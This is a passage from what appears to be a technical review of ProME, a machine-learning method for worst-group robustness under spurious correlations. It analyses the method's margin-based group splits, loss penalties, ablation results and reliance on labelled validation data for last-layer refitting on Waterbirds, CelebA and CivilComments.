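A waterbird on water might have a similarity of 0.8 to the waterbird prototype and 0.3 to the landbird one, for a margin of 0.5. A waterbird on land with similarities of 0.4 and 0.6 has a margin of −0.2. ProME puts the examples with margins up to the median in one group and the rest in the other, and continues training the same network on these groups. The standard version keeps the split fixed, while a variant recomputes it at regular intervals.

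Like GEORGE's loss component, this margin sorts examples by their loss, because ProME's classifier bases its score on the same difference in similarity.

A median split also limits how pure the groups can be. Images whose background conflicts with the bird make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, so they can be at most 10% of the low-margin half. Wang and colleagues report that conflicting images make up 68% of the low-margin group and 1% of the other, but these figures appear to come from the test images, half of which have conflicting backgrounds. Their measure of separation on the training set implies that about 96% of the conflicting images fall in the low-margin half. Recall is therefore very good, but more than nine in ten images in that half have backgrounds that match the bird.

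Instead of using group DRO, ProME minimizes the average of the two group losses plus two penalties. The first penalty is the variance of the two losses. With two groups, the larger loss equals the average plus the square root of this variance. For example, losses of 0.9 and 0.3 have an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09, and 0.6 + √0.09 = 0.9. The second penalty comes from invariant risk minimization and is zero only if slightly rescaling the scores would not reduce either group's loss.

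After this training, ProME discards the classifier and refits a linear layer on validation data with true subclass labels, as DFR does. Wang and colleagues changed one element of the first stage at a time on Waterbirds and measured worst-subclass accuracy before and after the refit:

| Source of groups | Split by | Penalties | Before refit | After refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in training | Margin | Yes | 78.9 ± 3.6% | 90.3 ± 1.8% |
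| Network in training | Loss | Yes | 81.2 ± 1.1% | 91.6 ± 1.2% |
| Frozen network | Margin | Yes | 69.0 ± 3.4% | 90.6 ± 1.0% |
| Network in training | Margin | No | 73.0 ± 1.0% | 90.7 ± 1.7% |

Taking the groups from the network in training instead of a frozen one adds about ten points before the refit, which supports the objection to frozen networks, but the difference disappears after the refit. Without the penalties (last row), the objective is the average of the losses on two equal halves of the data, which is ordinary ERM. Refitting this network's last layer with subclass labels gave about the same accuracy as the full method, so the inferred groups made no measurable difference to the final result.

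ProME relies heavily on labelled validation data. Wang and colleagues use them to pick one of the saved versions of the network, fit a new last layer for each version, tune its regularization and choose the final combination. They rank the refitted layers on the same images used to fit them, so the final choice is somewhat optimistic. On CelebA, refitting a single saved version gave 86.9%, while choosing among several gave 89.3% to 89.9%. The refit also needs enough rare examples. Using training images instead of validation images lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 73.8% on Waterbirds, whose smallest training subclass has 56 images, but only from 89.4% to 87.6% on CelebA, where the smallest has 1,387.

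In its main results, ProME reaches 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, against published DFR results of 92.9% and 88.3%. The gain is much larger on CivilComments, where the language model BERT classifies online comments as toxic or not and the groups depend on the identities they mention. ProME reaches 78.7% and DFR 70.1%, but the DFR figure comes from earlier work with its own settings. In a shorter test on the same data, the first-stage variants differed by 10.0 points before the refit and by 0.3 after it, so the choice of groups is unlikely to explain the 8.6-point gain.

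Refitting the last layer this way requires subclass labels. Before that step, ProME scores 78.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above GEORGE's standard 76.2% but below the 83.8% GEORGE reached with subclass labels for model selection.
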